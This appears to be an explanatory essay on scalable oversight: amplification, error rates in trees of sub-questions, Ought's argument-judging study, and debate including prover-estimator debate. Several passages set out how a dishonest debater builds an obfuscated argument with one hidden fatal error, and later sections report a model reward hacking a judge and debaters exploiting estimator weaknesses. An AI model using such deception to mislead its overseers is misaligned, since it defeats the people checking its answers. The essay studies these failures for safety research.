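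Breaking everything into tiny pieces also leaves a group unable to do some tasks well. It could no longer translate a sentence well, because no translator would be allowed to see the whole sentence. Small slices caused the same problem in the terrorist-plot experiment. So tiny pieces protect against misleading questions but cause more errors from missing context.

### Crowd workers, a lookup table or a manual

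How often all the copies fail together depends on what the person at each step is supposed to do. Researchers often discuss this using HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an idealised version of amplification without any trained model. In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of other people, who can consult still more people, and so on without limit.

Trusting the system seems to require more than knowing that every worker means well and reasons in a human way. If these people are like workers on Mechanical Turk, each using common sense on a short question, they could still, step by step, hand the decision over to a process that none of them would have approved as a whole, and nobody in the tree has the job of preventing that.

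Safety researchers could instead write down, say, 100 million possible questions in advance, with the sub-questions for each and a simple rule for combining the answers. A lookup table would then fill the human's role. More realistically, the researchers could write a manual on how to split questions safely and train workers to follow it. The case for trusting either version depends much more on the researchers' design and testing than on the workers' good intentions.

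The manual helps with reliability because workers who follow the same rules are more likely to ask the same sub-questions, which makes sharing sub-answers practical, and because researchers can measure how often workers break the rules. But a gap in the manual leads to an error that all the workers share. To prevent this, the researchers would have to foresee every important way the reasoning could go wrong, and part of the original appeal of amplification was that human judgment might cope with problems nobody had foreseen.

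### Trees that catch their own errors

An error in a sub-answer isn't always fatal, because the program can sometimes catch it. In Christiano and colleagues' shortest-route puzzle, the program queried the model for the first point on the route, then checked that the point was directly connected to the start. If it wasn't, the program returned a question mark instead of building on the bad answer.

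Suppose that whoever combines ten sub-answers notices and repairs a fraction $c$ of the wrong ones, and never spoils a right one. If $w_j$ is the chance that an answer $j$ levels above the bottom is wrong, and each combiner errs at rate $e$, then

$$w_j = 1 - (1-e)\bigl(1-(1-c)\,w_{j-1}\bigr)^{10}.$$

While errors are rare, each level multiplies inherited errors by about $10(1-c)$, so they stop growing only if combiners catch more than 90% of wrong sub-answers. With $e = 1\%$ and no voting, the tree with 1,111 answers succeeds 96% of the time if combiners catch 90% of wrong sub-answers, but only 24% if they catch half.

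Shortn's verifiers caught about half of the ungrammatical rewrites. A program that looks up whether two points are connected catches a far larger share of errors, so a tree of sub-questions probably needs little voting where such checks exist. Where a person has to judge whether a sub-answer is plausible, catching 90% of errors looks very demanding.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

The research organisation Ought tested how well people judge a single step of an argument without seeing the rest in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote a true or false claim about each one. They supported each claim with a small tree of subclaims and quotations, and a different expert added quotations against it. At least four judges saw each step on its own and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every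 step passed.

The table shows the results with the cut-offs that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true.

| | Claim alone | Claim and quotations | With subclaims (about 4 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted claims that were true | 2 of 2 | 9 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
| True claims that judges accepted | 8% | 36% | 42% |
| All claims judged correctly | 55% | 65% | 69% |

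Judges could therefore tell some good arguments from bad ones without seeing the whole argument. The results are fragile, though. Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the data, and another reasonable choice gave 59% instead of 69%. Its own staff wrote the claims and the trees. The experiment also couldn't show that trees with subclaims did better than quotations alone.

Accepting 42% of true claims over about four steps works out to passing each sound step about 81% of the time. At that rate, a true argument with 20 steps would be accepted less than 2% of the time.

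More judges per step wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the judges tended to make the same error. They leaned towards believing what they read, and for most steps their average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false. The best cut-off for trees with subclaims was therefore based on roughly the most sceptical judge at each step rather than the average.

Ought examined nine false claims that judges had accepted at one setting. In eight of them, the judges hadn't noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the quotations described the characters as "kids" and "brats". The review made clear elsewhere that they were adults, but no short quotation showed it. As in the crowd workflows, people had trouble noticing missing information.

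### Arguments with a fault nobody can find

Ought's false arguments had only a few steps, so someone who read the whole review could have found the fault. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe a harder case from their tests of *debate*. Debate is a method related to amplification in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judges a small part of the argument. In the tests, people played all the roles and argued mostly over physics problems. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

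Their simplest example is a very large number known to have factors that nobody can find. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there are none below some value $X$ and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without factoring the number. The dishonest debater can then split either statement in the same way.

They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim $F$. A debater picks a statement $A$ that has a 50% chance of being true, then argues that $A$ is true and that $A$ implies $F$. Exactly one of these two parts is wrong, the first if $A$ is false and the second if $A$ is true, but neither debater knows which. Splitting both parts in the same way gives four statements with one error among them, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, still with only one error.

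This is a serious problem for the idea that reliable steps make a reliable whole. In the argument with 1,024 statements, 99.9% of the steps are right, but the conclusion is certainly wrong. A judge who checks 50 statements at random finds the error about 5% of the time. Voting doesn't help either, because most voters will see only correct statements and approve them. The product rule assumes that errors occur at random, but here someone has deliberately included exactly one.

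The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones look much the same. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano worked out, less than half of the tree already had about 30 parts. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the simplest parts, a requirement that Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable.

The equivalent in amplification is splitting a question into sub-questions that include some the model can't answer. According to the discussion below Barnes and Christiano's post, a tree of sub-questions with this flaw can look just like a good one unless someone unpacks all of it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single error, or robust enough that only many errors would make it wrong.

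### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that nobody has to find the faulty step. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part where it thinks the estimate is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that part next. At the end, a human judges a part that is simple enough to check. The prover gains points if it correctly predicts whether the estimates will turn out to be too high or too low, and loses points if it is wrong.

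Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten parts, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Whichever part the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same again, the next estimate is off by about one point. The prover gains almost nothing, even though the estimator never had to locate the error.

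Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can always hold a dishonest prover to a low average score, using computation comparable to the prover's own. An honest prover can be sure of a better score only if its argument is *stable*. Suppose each part is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, with any pattern of dependence between the parts. The argument is $\rho$-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most

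$$\rho\,\epsilon.$$

For example, if two-thirds of a large set of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most of the studies support the drug has $\rho = 4$, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. An argument with ten parts that must all be right has $\rho = 10$.

An honest prover's guaranteed score is $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels. With three levels, this is 1/256 for $\rho = 4$ and 1/10,000 for $\rho = 10$. When any error in the tree is fatal, the method therefore keeps its guarantee but loses most of its advantage over searching the whole tree. The proven limit on the estimator's work also grows with the number of parts, $q$. It contains the factor $2^{3q}$, which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

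(The original version of the main theorem contained an error, because it defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. A revision in July 2026 corrected the definition and the proof.)

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain that a stable argument exists whenever the bottom of the tree has enough independent pieces of evidence. The construction uses von Neumann's majority votes, but on pieces of evidence instead of workers. The paper leaves open how often such evidence exists in practice, and whether a human judge can tell if three pieces are independent.

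Barnes praised the technical work in a reply, but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, because the difficulty had always been telling honest long arguments from dishonest ones, and a protocol can easily be safe by rejecting both. The objection seems right for arguments like mathematical proofs, where one bad step invalidates the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software check such proofs and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

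### Tests with trained models

Guan and Hou (2026) report the one direct test of the new protocol in *When Debate Fails*. They trained small language models, starting with one of about a billion parameters, to play prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions about long passages, with larger models standing in for the human judge. The players settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information, instead of learning to reason truthfully.

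Guan and Hou argue that size only partly explains the failure, because the theory assumes that each player finds a nearly best reply to the other, and ordinary training may never find one. That is plausible, but the models were so weak that the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability even before training. The test is better evidence that the protocol is hard to train than that its incentives are wrong.

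Ordinary debate has done better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers trained models on mathematics problems, with another model as judge. When they trained a single model to score well with the judge, its scores kept rising but its accuracy soon peaked and fell, whereas with debate both rose together. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared debate with having a single AI advise the judge, on problems in code, logic and mathematics. Debate improved the judge's decisions only if the judge was already above a certain level of ability.
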